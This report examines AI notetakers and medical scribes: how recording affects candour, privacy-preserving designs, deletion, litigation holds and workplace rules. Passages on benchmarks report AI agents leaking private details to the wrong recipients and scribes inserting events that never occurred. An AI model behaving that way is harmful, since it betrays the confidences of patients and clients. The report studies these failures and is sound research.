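KEYT's *AI notetakers have sat in on 1 in 3 US workers' meetings* describes a survey of 500 American workers that a law firm commissioned in July 2026. In it, 9.6 per cent said they would stop attending meetings if a company repeatedly recorded them without consent. This is one of the few figures on avoidance, but it concerns secret recording by a company, and leaving a sales call is easier than giving up a lawyer. The survey also found that 22.4 per cent couldn't say whether they had been recorded. Some may be guarded in every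 meeting, and others may never think about being recorded.

The largest dataset doesn't establish whether people say less when an AI is listening. The workplace researcher Rebecca Hinds and the notetaker company Read AI analysed 159,870 recorded meetings. According to Read AI, women spoke about 9 per cent more than their share of the participants would predict, and managers spoke only about 3 per cent more than other staff. Stoller (2026), in *AI notetakers are creating HR nightmares*, wrote that recorded meetings "lead" junior staff to speak nearly as much as managers. But in Katie Couric Media's *The Hidden "Taxes" Women Pay at Work*, Hinds said they couldn't attribute the shift in women's speaking time to the AI, because they didn't know what the same meetings would have looked like without it. Speaking time is also a poor measure of candour, because evasive answers are often longer than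 honest ones.

### Do people get used to it?

Reluctance might fade as people get used to recorders, as it seems to have for the clinician who treats eating disorders. But in *I, Robot?* (2025), one of the researchers kept a diary for seven months while software logged what they said, and noticed their self-censorship growing over the first two weeks. The researcher began avoiding words and tones they would normally use, and compared this to not swearing in front of children. One diary can't establish a pattern, but it suggests that a short trial could miss the effect or measure it at its strongest.

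Habituation would also leave the confidentiality problem unsolved. A patient who stops noticing the scribe talks as freely as before, but the scribe's provider still receives every word, which puts her in the same position as the roofer.

News about surveillance can make people more guarded. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that people viewed Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects less often after the June 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. Penney studied actual behaviour, which most research on AI listeners does not. The effect in a clinic could be much smaller, because a reader loses little by skipping an encyclopedia article, while a patient who hides a symptom risks the wrong treatment. It could also be larger, because what patients tell their doctors is about themselves.

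In *The Privilege Study* (1982), Daniel Shuman and Myron Weiner found little sign that a legal privilege affected what patients told their therapists, partly because few patients knew about it. If that still holds, uncertainty over rulings such as *Heppner* won't by itself make many people say less. An AI scribe may have more effect, because the clinician is supposed to tell the patient about it just before asking what is wrong.

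### An experiment to measure candour

Most patients accept an AI scribe when a clinician asks, but many expect to hold back on sensitive subjects. Nobody has shown how often they do hold back, or whether a more attentive doctor makes up for it, though a randomised trial could test both.

Researchers would first need to know what each patient had to tell. Before the visit, patients would fill in a confidential questionnaire about things people often hide from doctors, such as heavy drinking, drug use and missed medication. The doctor wouldn't see the answers. The researchers would then assign each patient at random to one of four kinds of visit:

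- The doctor types notes during the visit.
- The doctor writes notes afterwards, with no recorder in the room.
- An AI scribe records the visit after a brief notice.
- An AI scribe records the visit after a full explanation of who receives the audio and how long they keep it.

After each visit, the patient and the doctor would separately mark which topics the patient had disclosed. The researchers couldn't record the visits to check their answers, because that would put a recorder in all four groups.

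The doctor can face the patient in both the second and third groups, so comparing them would show the effect of the recording itself. Comparing the first and third would show what happens when a clinic replaces typing with a scribe. Patients could still refuse the scribe, but the analysis should keep them in their assigned groups, because otherwise the most guarded patients would drop out of the scribe groups and make recording look harmless.

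Suppose 60 per cent of patients with something to hide normally disclose it. Each group would need about 385 such patients, or roughly 1,540 in all, to give the study an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 50 per cent at the usual level of statistical significance. The real number would be higher, because patients of the same doctor tend to behave alike. To study avoidance, researchers could mention the scribe in appointment reminders from randomly chosen clinics and compare their cancellations with those at other clinics.

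A trial with lawyers would be harder, because a client who tells researchers what she said to her lawyer might waive her privilege. Legal aid offices could use an AI notetaker in randomly chosen meetings, with consent, and then ask every client one anonymous question: did you leave out anything you thought your lawyer might need to know? A yes or no wouldn't reveal what a client had left out. The question would miss clients who didn't realise that a fact mattered, but random assignment should spread them evenly between the two groups.

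## Which product designs keep a conversation confidential?

A patient who holds back in front of an AI scribe might speak freely if she knew that the recording never left the room. Some products now work that way. Others delete the audio quickly, encrypt it, or process it on servers that their own operator can't read. None of these designs covers all six of the ways in which a confidential conversation can get out:

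- Someone doesn't notice that the product is recording, like the roofer's lawyer.
- The provider's staff or vendors can hear or read the conversation.
- The provider reuses it, usually to train AI models.
- Police or an opponent compel someone to hand it over.
- The software sends the transcript to the wrong people, as Lindsay Waninger says happened after her dismissal.
- Copies survive long after anyone needs them.

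### Keeping the words on the device

An on-device scribe runs the speech recognition and the note-writing model on the clinician's own hardware. *MDwAIstScheduler* (Mardian and Liu, 2026) describes one that a doctor wears on a belt. For example, the doctor says that the patient's blood pressure is 148 over 92 and that she should start lisinopril. One model turns the speech into text, and a second, small enough to run on the device, picks out the reading and the prescription. Only those entries go to the clinic's record system, as drafts for the doctor to approve.

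If a scribe runs entirely on the doctor's device, the company that made it never receives the audio, so it can't listen to it, train on it or produce it in response to a subpoena. A court can still force the doctor to hand over whatever the device stores. OpenWhispr's *Dictation software for therapists* says that in local mode the audio never leaves the device, but the company also sells cloud transcription and syncing, so a therapist could lose that protection by changing a setting. *The association of transformer-based sentiment analysis with symptom distress and deterioration* describes a counselling centre that transcribed sessions on a secure local system, but only after its video platform had stored the recordings.

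Material on a device also needs protection from other software on that device. Windows Recall encrypts the screen images it saves. According to Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024), only operations inside an isolated part of the system can use the keys. iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability* reports that the security researcher Alexander Hagenah extracted the images anyway in 2026. He inserted code into the ordinary program that displays the images after decryption, so he did not have to break the encryption. The attack needs no administrator rights, but it starts only after the user has unlocked Recall. Microsoft replied that this behaviour fits Recall's documented design. Malicious software on the roofer's laptop could use the same method to read any letter from her lawyer that she had opened on screen.

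### Promises to delete

If a cloud product discards the audio once it has a transcript, as Granola does, nobody can later play the recording to a jury. But the roofer's admission is nearly as damaging in text, and the provider still has the whole conversation while processing it. Deleting the audio also doesn't reassure everyone. *WSCoach* (2025) describes a wearable that alerts people when they use words they want to avoid. The device discarded the audio at once and kept little more than word counts, but three of its 12 test users still worried about it processing sensitive speech.

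Under a zero-retention contract, the provider promises to keep nothing once it has returned the result. A customer needs to check which company is making the promise, because a notetaker's provider may get that promise from its AI vendors and still store every transcript itself, as Fireflies does.

The promise is also hard to verify. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a technical description of the company's AI servers, points out that outsiders generally can't confirm that a cloud service doesn't log certain data, and that the service itself may struggle to guarantee this. A software update might accidentally start recording customers' requests, or an engineer tracing a fault might save thousands of them. Apple is promoting an alternative, but the criticism is fair. A court can also override a deletion policy, as one did in 2025 when it ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted.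 A clinic can sue a vendor that breaks its contract, but that won't make the recording private again.

### Servers their operator can't read

End-to-end encryption scrambles a message on the sender's device so that only the recipient's device can unscramble it. It suits calls and messages because the company in the middle only has to carry them, but an AI model has to read a conversation to summarise it. Meta's *Private Processing technical whitepaper* acknowledges that AI that runs on servers usually requires the provider to see what users send. A notetaker therefore has to join an encrypted call as a participant or capture the audio on someone's computer after it is decrypted. A provider could encrypt the finished transcript with a key that only the customer holds. That would make a warrant served on the provider much less useful, but the provider would already have processed the unencrypted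 conversation.

Sealed hardware is meant to keep a server's operator from seeing the conversation. The server processes the conversation in an isolated environment, which the user's device checks before sending anything.

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle requests too demanding for an iPhone. Before sending a request, the phone checks a cryptographic fingerprint of each available server's software against a public log. It sends nothing to a server whose fingerprint isn't in the log, and it encrypts the request so that only the approved servers can read it. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address, so an attacker who controls one server can't easily direct a particular person's requests to it. The server deletes the data after responding. It has no remote login for engineers and no general-purpose logging, and it changes its storage keys whenever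 it restarts.

Within 90 days of adding the software to the log, Apple also publishes it for researchers to inspect. If a government forced Apple to install software that kept people's requests, outsiders might find out. In *PCC* (2024), the security firm Trail of Bits called the design far better than many others, but noted that Apple's claim to retain nothing holds only if it doesn't train models on the requests.

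Google's rival system is closer to an AI notetaker because, according to Google's *Private AI Compute*, the Recorder app on Pixel phones uses it to summarise transcripts. Google says in a technical brief that an external auditor validated the first release and that Google plans to allow deeper independent checks later. The security firm NCC Group found that timing differences could reveal users' identities under certain conditions, according to The Hacker News' *Google launches Private AI Compute* (2025). Google rated the risk as low.

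Meta built a third system to summarise WhatsApp messages. Before the launch, auditors found 28 problems, eight of them serious, according to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). One involved configuration files that the server loaded after taking its fingerprint. A Meta insider could have used them to add code that copied every message, and users' phones would still have approved the server. Meta fixed 16 of the problems completely and four partly, and left eight minor ones unfixed. The audit is encouraging about the basic idea, but it also shows that a small mistake could easily have defeated it.

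A physical attack is harder to fix. In October 2025 researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, which reads secrets as they pass between a server's processor and its memory. SecurityWeek reports that the attack used equipment costing under $1,000 and defeated the latest protections from Intel and AMD, as well as the check that confirms Nvidia's AI chips are running securely. Neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix, according to SC Media. The attacker needs physical access to the server, which rules out most criminals but not necessarily people who work in the data centre.

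Apple now also runs Private Cloud Compute in Google's data centres, on Intel and Nvidia hardware. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the company doesn't rely on those chips' protections alone. It also keeps a tamper-evident ledger of every Google machine involved and requires proof from at least two independent vendors for the riskiest components.

Sealed hardware could also help in court. A provider that can't read a conversation has a good defense under the capability test that some California judges apply to wiretap claims. The roofer could also more easily compare the provider to a telephone company when she claims privilege. But the summary is sent back to her device, and the foreman's lawyer can ask her for it.

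### People who didn't choose the device

Molly Quinn, a librarian in Arkansas, had seen the same therapist for two years when the therapist mentioned trying an AI notetaker. Quinn asked for time to research it. Halfway through that session, according to NPR's *Therapists are using AI to take notes*, she noticed that the therapist wasn't writing anything and had propped up an iPad, and she realised it was recording.

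A recording light might have alerted Quinn sooner, if she had known what it meant. *The Pen* (2026), which describes an ear-worn assistant, cites research on wearable cameras in which unclear recording signals undermined the trust of both wearers and bystanders. A spoken notice reaches people who aren't looking at the device, but not anyone who arrives later. Neither a light nor a spoken notice gives people a way to stop the recording.

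A product could instead stay off until everyone present has agreed. On a video call, each participant could press a button, and the recorder could pause whenever someone new joined. In a therapist's office, the patient could tap the screen. This design would have given Quinn the requested time, and it would have revealed the roofer's forgotten notetaker before she said anything. But one hesitant participant could block the product for everyone, which gives companies a reason not to build it this way.

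Other designs try to filter out bystanders' voices. Zhan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting Bystander Privacy via Selective Hearing in Audio LLMs*, gave AI models recordings of one main speaker with someone else talking in the background. They told the models to listen only to the main speaker, then asked about both. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly declined 59 per cent of the questions about the bystander. Two open models that the researchers had trained for the task declined 94 and 96 per cent. Without the instruction to ignore the bystander, those two models answered more than 80 per cent of the same questions correctly. The recording still contained the bystander's words, so anyone who could change the instructions could use the model to recover them.

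A safer design discards other people's speech before storing anything. The assistant in *Listening Alone, Understanding Together* (2026) listens continuously but keeps only speech that matches its owner's voice. It still has to analyse everyone's speech to decide whose to keep, and a therapist who used it would have a record of only their own side of each session.

Apps can also protect what is on the screen. Signal, an encrypted messaging app, blocks Recall with a copy-protection setting meant for films, so Windows captures a blank rectangle instead of the messages (jlund, *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall*, 2025). The setting can stop screen readers and magnifiers from working, but Signal used it because Microsoft hadn't given app developers a more precise control. Signal's help page *Screen Security* says the block is on by default in Windows 11 but covers only the user's own device.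 If the roofer turns it off, Recall can capture her lawyer's messages on her computer even if he has the block on.

### Can software recognise a confidential conversation?

An AI listener could in theory recognise a confidential conversation and stop recording, or leave the private parts out of its summary. A list of forbidden words wouldn't be enough, because the roofer says "timesheets" on plenty of ordinary calls. The software would need to apply what the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls contextual integrity. *Capable but Careless* (2026) summarises this as the theory that information shared in one setting comes with norms about who may receive it, in what form and for what purpose. Under those norms, the therapist may hear the roofer's admission but may not pass it on to the foreman.

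Current models often break such norms. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 AI agents on 936 office tasks that involved private details the agents didn't need to share. In one, an agent running GPT-6 Astra included a sensitive background-check record in an update to a hiring manager about a candidate. The share of tasks in which an agent leaked something ranged from 32.5 per cent (Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code) to 94.4 per cent (Gemini 3.8 Flash). These rates are far higher than ordinary use would produce, because the researchers worded the tasks to encourage oversharing and kept only those that had already made another agent leak. The comparison between kinds of information is more useful. On average, the agents leaked 17.1 per cent of the credit-card details but 84.7 per cent of the personal preferences. An admission about shortened timesheets may be closer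 to a personal preference, because it has no standard format to mark it as secret.

*MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.5 revealed private information in 14 per cent of one-to-one conversations and 27 per cent of comparable group conversations. The group figure is more relevant to a notetaker that emails the same summary to everyone. Small open models, which a clinic could run on its own computers, leaked private information in 57 to 70 per cent of group conversations. A clinic that keeps its recordings away from a cloud provider may therefore have to accept a model that is worse at judging what to leave out.

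Speech models must also identify who is asking. *VoxPrivacy* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine speech models would keep one person's secret from another person using the same device. Most of the open models did about as well as a coin toss when the right answer depended on who was speaking.

Models don't always act on their own judgements about what is appropriate to share. In *MPCI-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored well when asked whether sharing something would be appropriate, but it sent private images in over 90 per cent of the cases where it should have withheld them.

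Training can help protect confidentiality. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports that training cut a small model's violations from about 26 per cent to under 5 per cent on CIMemories, a test of what assistants reveal from memory. That result may be hard to reproduce because many of the labels in the published test data are blank, according to *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026). Strict limits on what an assistant recalls can also reduce leaks, but they can make it omit details it is allowed to share, which in a medical note could include symptoms. In *HEAMS* (2026), an assistant with its user's whole history in view leaked 51 per cent of the details it should have withheld. A memory system with strict recall rules reduced this to 17 per cent, but the share of permitted details it passed on fell from 97 to 57 per cent.

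Even a perfect detector would have to listen to a conversation before identifying it as confidential. If it runs in the cloud, the provider will already have received the conversation. A detector on the device does less harm, but it may not recognise the subject until the roofer has finished her admission. Using a signal other than speech could partly solve this problem. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) describes MeMic, which turns on a microphone when it senses vibrations from the wearer's own voice. It avoids recording while the wearer is silent, but still picks up anyone who talks at the same time as the wearer. A simpler option would be a calendar rule that prevents the roofer's notetaker from starting in any meeting that includes her lawyer's email address.

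### How the designs compare

In the table, "stops" means the design prevents the failure when it works as intended, and "promise" means protection depends entirely on the provider keeping its word.

| Design | Unnoticed capture | Provider access | Provider reuse | Compelled disclosure | Misdirected transcript | Over-long storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-device processing | No | Stops | Stops | Reduces | Reduces | No |
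| Immediate deletion of audio | No | No | Reduces | Reduces | No | Reduces |
| Zero-retention contract | No | Reduces | Promise | Reduces | No | Promise |
| End-to-end encrypted storage | No | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | No | No |
| Sealed hardware | No | Stops | Stops | Reduces | No | Reduces |
| Recording light or spoken notice | Reduces | No | No | No | No | No |
| Everyone's consent before capture | Stops | No | No | No | No | No |
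| Bystander voice filter on the device | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces |
| Screen-capture blocking | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces |
| Automatic detection on the device | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces |

The designs in the last three rows reduce the risk of leaks because a product can't later leak words it never stored, but each design helps only with the speech or text it catches. None of them prevents compelled disclosure, since a court can order whoever holds the finished note to produce it.

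The more surprising gap is in the column for misdirected transcripts. Fireflies would have emailed Waninger the transcript even if her former employer had used the best sealed hardware available. A notetaker can prevent this without cryptography by holding its notes until its owner has read them and chosen who should receive them. *REMORA* (2026), a design for a voice-based memory assistant, similarly requires reviewable records, reliable deletion and a visible sign of recording instead of making them optional.

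### One therapy session, three scribes

Suppose the roofer tells her therapist about the foreman and the timesheets. The therapist might use a free consumer notetaker, a cloud scribe under a HIPAA contract, or a scribe that runs entirely on the therapist's laptop. Twofold, which sells a cloud scribe to therapists, advertises terms typical of such products: a business associate agreement, deletion of the audio after processing, and no AI training on sessions.

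| Scribe | What exists afterwards | Who could obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer cloud notetaker | A transcript and summary on the provider's servers, perhaps the audio, backups, emailed copies and training data | The provider's staff and vendors, anyone with a sharing link, police with a warrant, and an opponent if the privilege fails |
| Contracted cloud scribe | The signed note in the clinic's records, and perhaps a transcript for a limited time | Clinic staff with access to the chart, the vendor during processing, and a court if an exception or waiver applies |
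| On-device scribe | The signed note, plus any audio or transcript that the therapist hasn't deleted from the laptop | Clinic staff with access to the chart, anyone who gets into the laptop or its backups, and a court if an exception or waiver applies |

All three designs leave a signed note, which includes the story of the timesheets unless the therapist removes it. The on-device scribe has the clearest advantage while the session is being processed, but it loses much of that advantage if the laptop automatically backs up its files to an ordinary cloud account.

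### What the more private designs cost

Local models may make more mistakes. *Development and validation of large language model rating scales* compared human transcripts of 342 German therapy sessions with those from WhisperX, free software that a clinic can run itself. The average error rate was about 27 per cent, counting every wrong, missing or added word. Many such errors are harmless, but a missing "not" could reverse what a patient said. *Evaluating large language model performance and reliability in scoring picture description tasks* reports that WhisperX also sometimes repeated phrases or found speech in background chatter.

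Writing the note adds errors. Thomas, Mudgal and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Privacy, Increasing Accessibility, and Reducing Cost*, trained a very small model to write medical notes inside a web browser. Training reduced the number of test notes with major fabrications from 85 of 140 to 35. Mardian and Liu's newer system did much better, extracting the right information from 98 per cent of test utterances. But they tested it on only 98 utterances, all short clinical statements of the kind a doctor might dictate. Condensing fifty minutes of conversation into a therapist's note is a different task.

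Processing speech all day also drains a battery, which matters more for wearables than for a laptop the therapist can plug in. Mardian and Liu don't say how long their belt-worn device lasts on a charge, and they haven't yet tried it with practising doctors. Local software may be cheaper because it can avoid the fee for a cloud scribe, which Commure's *AI Therapy Notes* (2026) advertises at $59 a month, or $708 a year. But the therapist needs a capable computer and has to look after its security herself.

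Deleting the recording quickly may destroy the only proof that the note is wrong. Cloud scribes make mistakes too. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six and found that all of them left out words. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* warns that scribes may insert standard passages about things that never happened in the visit, much as Jose Saucedo alleges happened with his consent at Sharp. It adds that deletion can erase patients' own accounts of their illness, but that a stored transcript creates security risks and may contradict the note in a lawsuit. *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* argues that clinics should audit transcripts to check doctors' reasoning.

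For therapy, deleting the audio after a short delay seems better than deleting it immediately or keeping it indefinitely. An AI scribe could keep the audio on the therapist's laptop until she has checked and signed the note, then delete it automatically. She could use the recording to correct the scribe's mistakes, but a client who later disputed the signed note would have no recording to rely on.

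## What rules should firms, clinics and courts set?

Even if the roofer's lawyer had used the most private notetaker on the market, the roofer's own notetaker would still have recorded their call. A firm or clinic therefore also needs rules about which tools may run, who receives the notes and when they are deleted. Written instructions alone are unreliable. The Ontario hospital whose liver rounds Otter recorded had a policy against using personal email addresses for work, but the physician used his anyway.

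### Why defaults matter more than reminders

A default is a setting that applies until someone changes it, and many people never do. In an analysis of 58 studies with 73,675 participants, summarised by the Rotman School of Management, people given two options chose the preselected one about 27 per cent more often than the other, on average. The effect varied widely, and two studies found the reverse.

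The gap can be much larger in real software. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) examined about 3.4 million websites in Germany and four Central European countries to see which ones carried a signal telling AI companies not to train on their content. When a hosting company or shop platform turned this opt-out on by default, 60 to 95 per cent of its sites had it. When site owners had to turn it on themselves, at most 2.1 per cent did. Website owners may behave differently from meeting hosts. Platforms also attract different customers, but that alone is unlikely to explain so wide a gap.

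Owners of listening devices also rarely change their settings. *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users* (2019) surveyed 116 people and found that almost half didn't know their speaker's maker was storing their recordings permanently. Very few had ever deleted one. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, Amazon said that fewer than 0.03 per cent of its customers used the "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" setting before it withdrew the option, though few Echo models supported it.

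In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants and found that knowing a provider's training policy predicted whether they protected themselves, but being concerned about privacy did not. It is therefore worth teaching staff what a product does, though a good default also protects people who missed the training.

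Many notetaker defaults currently favour recording. Carleton College's *An uninvited guest* warns that Otter may still join the meetings of someone who connected a calendar and stopped using the product long ago. In July Google (2026) announced automatic notes for meetings of three or more people, starting no earlier than 21 September. The setting is on by default for its Business Standard and Business Plus plans and off for the larger Enterprise plans. A call between the roofer and her lawyer would trigger it only if someone else, such as her accountant, joined.

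Sharing is often automatic too. The University of Waterloo's *Stop Otter.ai from joining meetings and sharing transcripts* says that Otter shares transcripts by default. Google's *New admin controls for "Take notes for me" sharing settings* (2026) lists the default recipients as everyone in the organisation who was invited, which could include people who never attended. An administrator can limit sharing to the hosts and stop them from widening it. That takes one person a few minutes, whereas a memo works only if every employee follows it before every call.

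### Before, during and after the meeting

Before a confidential meeting, an organisation should limit its staff to approved tools, so that the conversation doesn't reach a provider whose terms nobody has read. Under Ontario's guidance on AI scribes, clinics should complete a privacy impact assessment before introducing one and have written policies that name the authorised systems, according to Baker McKenzie's *Canada* (2026). Approved tools should stay off until someone chooses to use them, to prevent unintended recordings.

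Organisers should also remove people from recurring invitations when they leave the organisation, because a former employee's bot can keep joining meetings through an old link. The analyst at the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario recommended that the hospital audit this.

The engagement letter should tell clients to turn off their own notetakers, keep the lawyer's messages away from AI agents and not ask a chatbot about the advice, so that they don't give up privilege by accident. Since the first call may come before the client signs anything, the calendar invitation should include the same warning. Amy Dufrane, who runs the human resources training company HRCI, suggested polite wording to the Associated Press: "Our company policy is that this meeting cannot be recorded."

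At the start of the meeting, the host should admit each participant by name from a waiting room, which keeps out uninvited bots. The host should then ask whether anything is recording on anyone's computer, phone, glasses or smart speaker. The roofer's notetaker didn't appear in the participant list, so asking was probably the only way her lawyer could have discovered it. Google has developed a setting that makes participants agree before recording starts, but Google's *Require explicit consent for Take Notes with Gemini, recordings, and transcripts* (2026) says the setting is off by default and that the company paused its release in June.

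If everyone agrees to use a notetaker, someone should pause it before legal advice or a sensitive disclosure. The Associated Press describes groups saving delicate topics for the end and turning the notetaker off for them. Lawyers would be safer keeping it off until the last five minutes, when they agree on next steps with the client, because a client may confess in the first five. Doctors need notes on the patient's history, so they can't wait until the end, but they can offer a pause before asking about drugs, sex or mental health.

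When the other side leaves a negotiation, the people who remain should hang up and start a new call. This avoids the kind of leak Lindsay Waninger describes.

Afterwards, the notes should go only to the host, who corrects them, including the speaker labels, before sharing them with anyone else. This works best within a day or two, while people still remember what they said. The Star gives the example of software that transcribes "does matter" as "doesn't matter", an error that nobody may be able to correct years later. The recording and transcript also need a fixed deletion date, so that old conversations don't pile up where a hacker or opponent could find them.

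### What to demand from a provider

Privacy settings can't cover everything a provider does. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) audited AI products including ChatGPT and Meta AI. It found that users could delete data in 27 of 30 products and opt out of model training in 18 of 29, but could opt out of human review in only 6 of 30. Zou's respondents most wanted to avoid human review. In an experiment with hypothetical plans, they valued avoiding it at $11.20 a month, more than they valued preventing model training.

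A firm or clinic should get at least five terms in writing.

| Term | What it should require | What the customer can verify |
|---|---|---|
| No training | Neither the provider nor its vendors train on the content, even after removing names | The contract and account settings, but not what happens on the servers |
| Short retention | Audio and transcripts disappear after a stated number of days | Whether they disappear from the account, but not from vendors' systems |
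| Notice of legal demands | The provider tells the customer before disclosing anything, unless the law forbids it | Nothing until a demand arrives, and perhaps not then |
| Deletion from backups | The provider erases the last copy by a stated date and confirms it in writing | That the confirmation arrived, but not that it is true |
| Record of access | A log shows everyone who opened a file, including the provider's staff | Access by its own users; access by the provider's staff only through an independent audit |

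The deletion term should also cover metadata, such as a meeting's title, time and participants. Danielle Kays, a lawyer who represents businesses, told the Associated Press that metadata can stay with a provider after the content is gone. The foreman would learn a good deal from an entry called "Timesheets" with a lawyer's name beside it.

A customer can test some of these promises by recording a meeting that contains nothing confidential. Two employees could record themselves reading a recipe, open the transcript from both accounts and check whether the log lists both visits. They could then delete the transcript and check whether an old sharing link still opens it. K&L Gates' *Preserving AI-Generated ESI in Anticipation of Litigation* (2026) warns that some AI tools keep records only in audit logs that the customer must set up, so someone has to configure the log before the test.

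A provider's promises are useful even if the customer can't check them. Judge Rakoff counted Anthropic's privacy policy against Heppner, so a contract that forbids training and sharing should help a client argue that she expected confidentiality. Such a contract also gives the customer grounds to sue if the provider breaks it. A solo lawyer can't usually negotiate these terms, but can choose a provider that already offers them. Goodwin's *AI Chatbots, Privilege, and Pitfalls* advises putting similar conditions in agreements with outside vendors who help with privileged work, since their AI tools may keep what the vendors type.

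### When a lawsuit stops the deletion

A deletion date can conflict with the duty to preserve evidence. In the United States, the duty starts when someone reasonably anticipates a lawsuit, which may be long before anyone files one, according to Faegre Drinker's *Your Next Litigation Hold Should Cover AI Chat Logs* (2026). From then on, a company has to suspend routine deletion of anything relevant, a step lawyers call a litigation hold. England and Wales have a similar rule, which extends to documents that harm the case of the side holding them, according to Lewis Silkin's *The duty to preserve documents* (2026).

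Routine deletion before that point is usually safe. Favro, in *Recent Cases Spotlight Retention Lessons for AI Content from Video Recordings*, describes two rulings from August 2025. In *Johnson v. Tuskegee University*, a man wanted a Zoom recording of a 2022 meeting he had attended with the university's general counsel. The university deleted recordings after 30 days and could recover them for another 30. The judge refused to impose sanctions because the recording was gone months before the university learned of the lawsuit. In *Malhotra v. CVS Health*, the company also avoided sanctions. It had deleted Teams messages after 90 days and had recorded video meetings only when a user chose to.

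Neither case involved AI transcripts, but Favro, a lawyer who specialises in electronic evidence, thinks the same reasoning applies to them. Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge, said in HaystackID's *The Discovery Mismatch* that such outcomes came about because the organisations "had policies in place and they were following their policies."

Suppose the roofer's notetaker follows Tuskegee's schedule, with deletion after 30 days and recovery possible for 30 more.

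| Date | What happens | What the roofer should do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | The notetaker records a crew meeting about overtime | Nothing, if she has no reason to expect a dispute |
| 1 April | The software deletes the transcript but can still recover it | Nothing |
| 20 April | The foreman threatens to sue | Turn off automatic deletion, recover the March transcript and tell staff and the provider in writing to keep relevant records |
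| 24 April | The forgotten notetaker records her call with her lawyer | Keep the transcript, restrict access to it and tell her lawyer |
| 1 May | The March transcript would have become unrecoverable | Nothing more, because she has saved it |
| 10 September | The foreman sues and later asks for her records | Hand over the March transcript and claim privilege for the April one |
| After the case ends | No appeal or related claim remains | End the hold and let deletion resume |

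The foreman's lawyer might argue that she should have expected a lawsuit sooner, perhaps when the foreman first complained about his pay. If she lets the March transcript be deleted on 1 May and nothing can replace it, a federal judge can order whatever is necessary to remedy the harm to the foreman's case. But the judge can tell jurors to presume the transcript was unfavourable to her only after finding that she meant to deprive the foreman of it.

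Deliberately deleting conversations with an AI may not keep them out of court. PYMNTS describes *Fortis Advisors v. Krafton*, in which the head of a South Korean games company used ChatGPT to plan how to avoid paying a $250 million earnout, a payment owed after a takeover. He deleted the conversations, but a Delaware court quoted them.

The timeline also shows a limit of deletion dates. The roofer called her lawyer because of the foreman's threat, so the duty to preserve evidence had begun before the notetaker started recording. Many clients consult lawyers for the same reason, and for them a 30-day deletion rule comes too late. But the duty to preserve existing evidence doesn't normally require anyone to create a recording, so keeping the notetaker off is better protection. Clinics face a similar problem if a patient complains of an injury during a recorded visit, because they may have to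 keep audio that they would otherwise delete.

A firm should decide by category which meetings it records. PYMNTS cites a warning from the law firm Mayer Brown that recording some meetings but not the favourable ones can create problems with evidence. HaystackID says that letting employees choose which recordings to keep invites questions about their motives. A written rule against recording any meeting with a lawyer is much easier to defend than case-by-case choices.

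### Ban notetakers or allow them under conditions?

Some advisers would ban AI notetakers from sensitive meetings. In Dykema's *Does Your AI Notetaker Waive Your Attorney-Client Privilege?*, the corporate lawyer Jeffrey Gifford recommends banning them from board meetings because the software captures remarks that a human notetaker would know to leave out. Dufrane doesn't think companies should use AI notetakers at all. A ban is simple to explain, and it doesn't depend on how a court eventually rules on privilege.

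Others would allow AI listeners under conditions. Clifford Chance advises companies to approve particular products, restrict recording of sensitive discussions and turn off automatic sharing. It also suggests that lawyers' own notes may be better for legal advice. The New York City Bar permits lawyers to record with consent, and 2Civility recommends the same approach in Illinois. Supporters can point out that a ban doesn't stop an AI listener from running on a client's laptop. Otter recorded doctors at the Ontario hospital even though the hospital had never approved it.

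A complete ban would harm some people more than others. A client who shares no language with her lawyer may depend on AI translation if she can't afford a human interpreter. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario lists better language access among the uses of AI in health care. Deaf clients may rely on live captions, and people with memory problems may need a record of what their doctor said. The Americans with Disabilities Act generally requires law offices and clinics to provide aids that clients need to communicate, so a ban could be illegal if the office offered no effective alternative.

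People without lawyers have the most to lose from a broad rule. Sohyon Warner and Archie Morgan both used AI to run their own cases, and neither had a legal team to take notes instead. Clinicians would also lose time. IAPP cites an Ontario trial with 150 physicians in which AI scribes saved upward of 10 hours a week, though the randomised trial at UCLA found a much smaller benefit.

Most of the legal danger comes from the saved record, while translation and captions help people during the conversation. A firm could therefore ban saved recordings of legal advice but allow live captions and translation that leave no transcript, preferably on the user's own device. A client who needs a record could get a short written summary from her lawyer. Notetakers are easier to justify in ordinary medical visits, where the clinic needs a detailed note anyway and a HIPAA contract restricts the company that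 supplies the notetaker. In therapy, where patients have more to keep private, the notetaker should stay off unless the patient agrees in writing, as Illinois already requires.

### What courts can add

Judges can prevent some disputes by writing clearer protective orders. Kansas's optional clause restricts anyone who "submits" confidential material to an AI tool, and Alan Tillman's dispute with Airbnb showed how easily people can disagree about what that word means. A better clause would specify whether giving an AI agent access to a folder counts as submitting its contents, and would treat software that runs entirely on the user's own computer separately. Judges could also require contract terms that a litigant can read, as Judge Dominguez Braswell did in *Morgan*.

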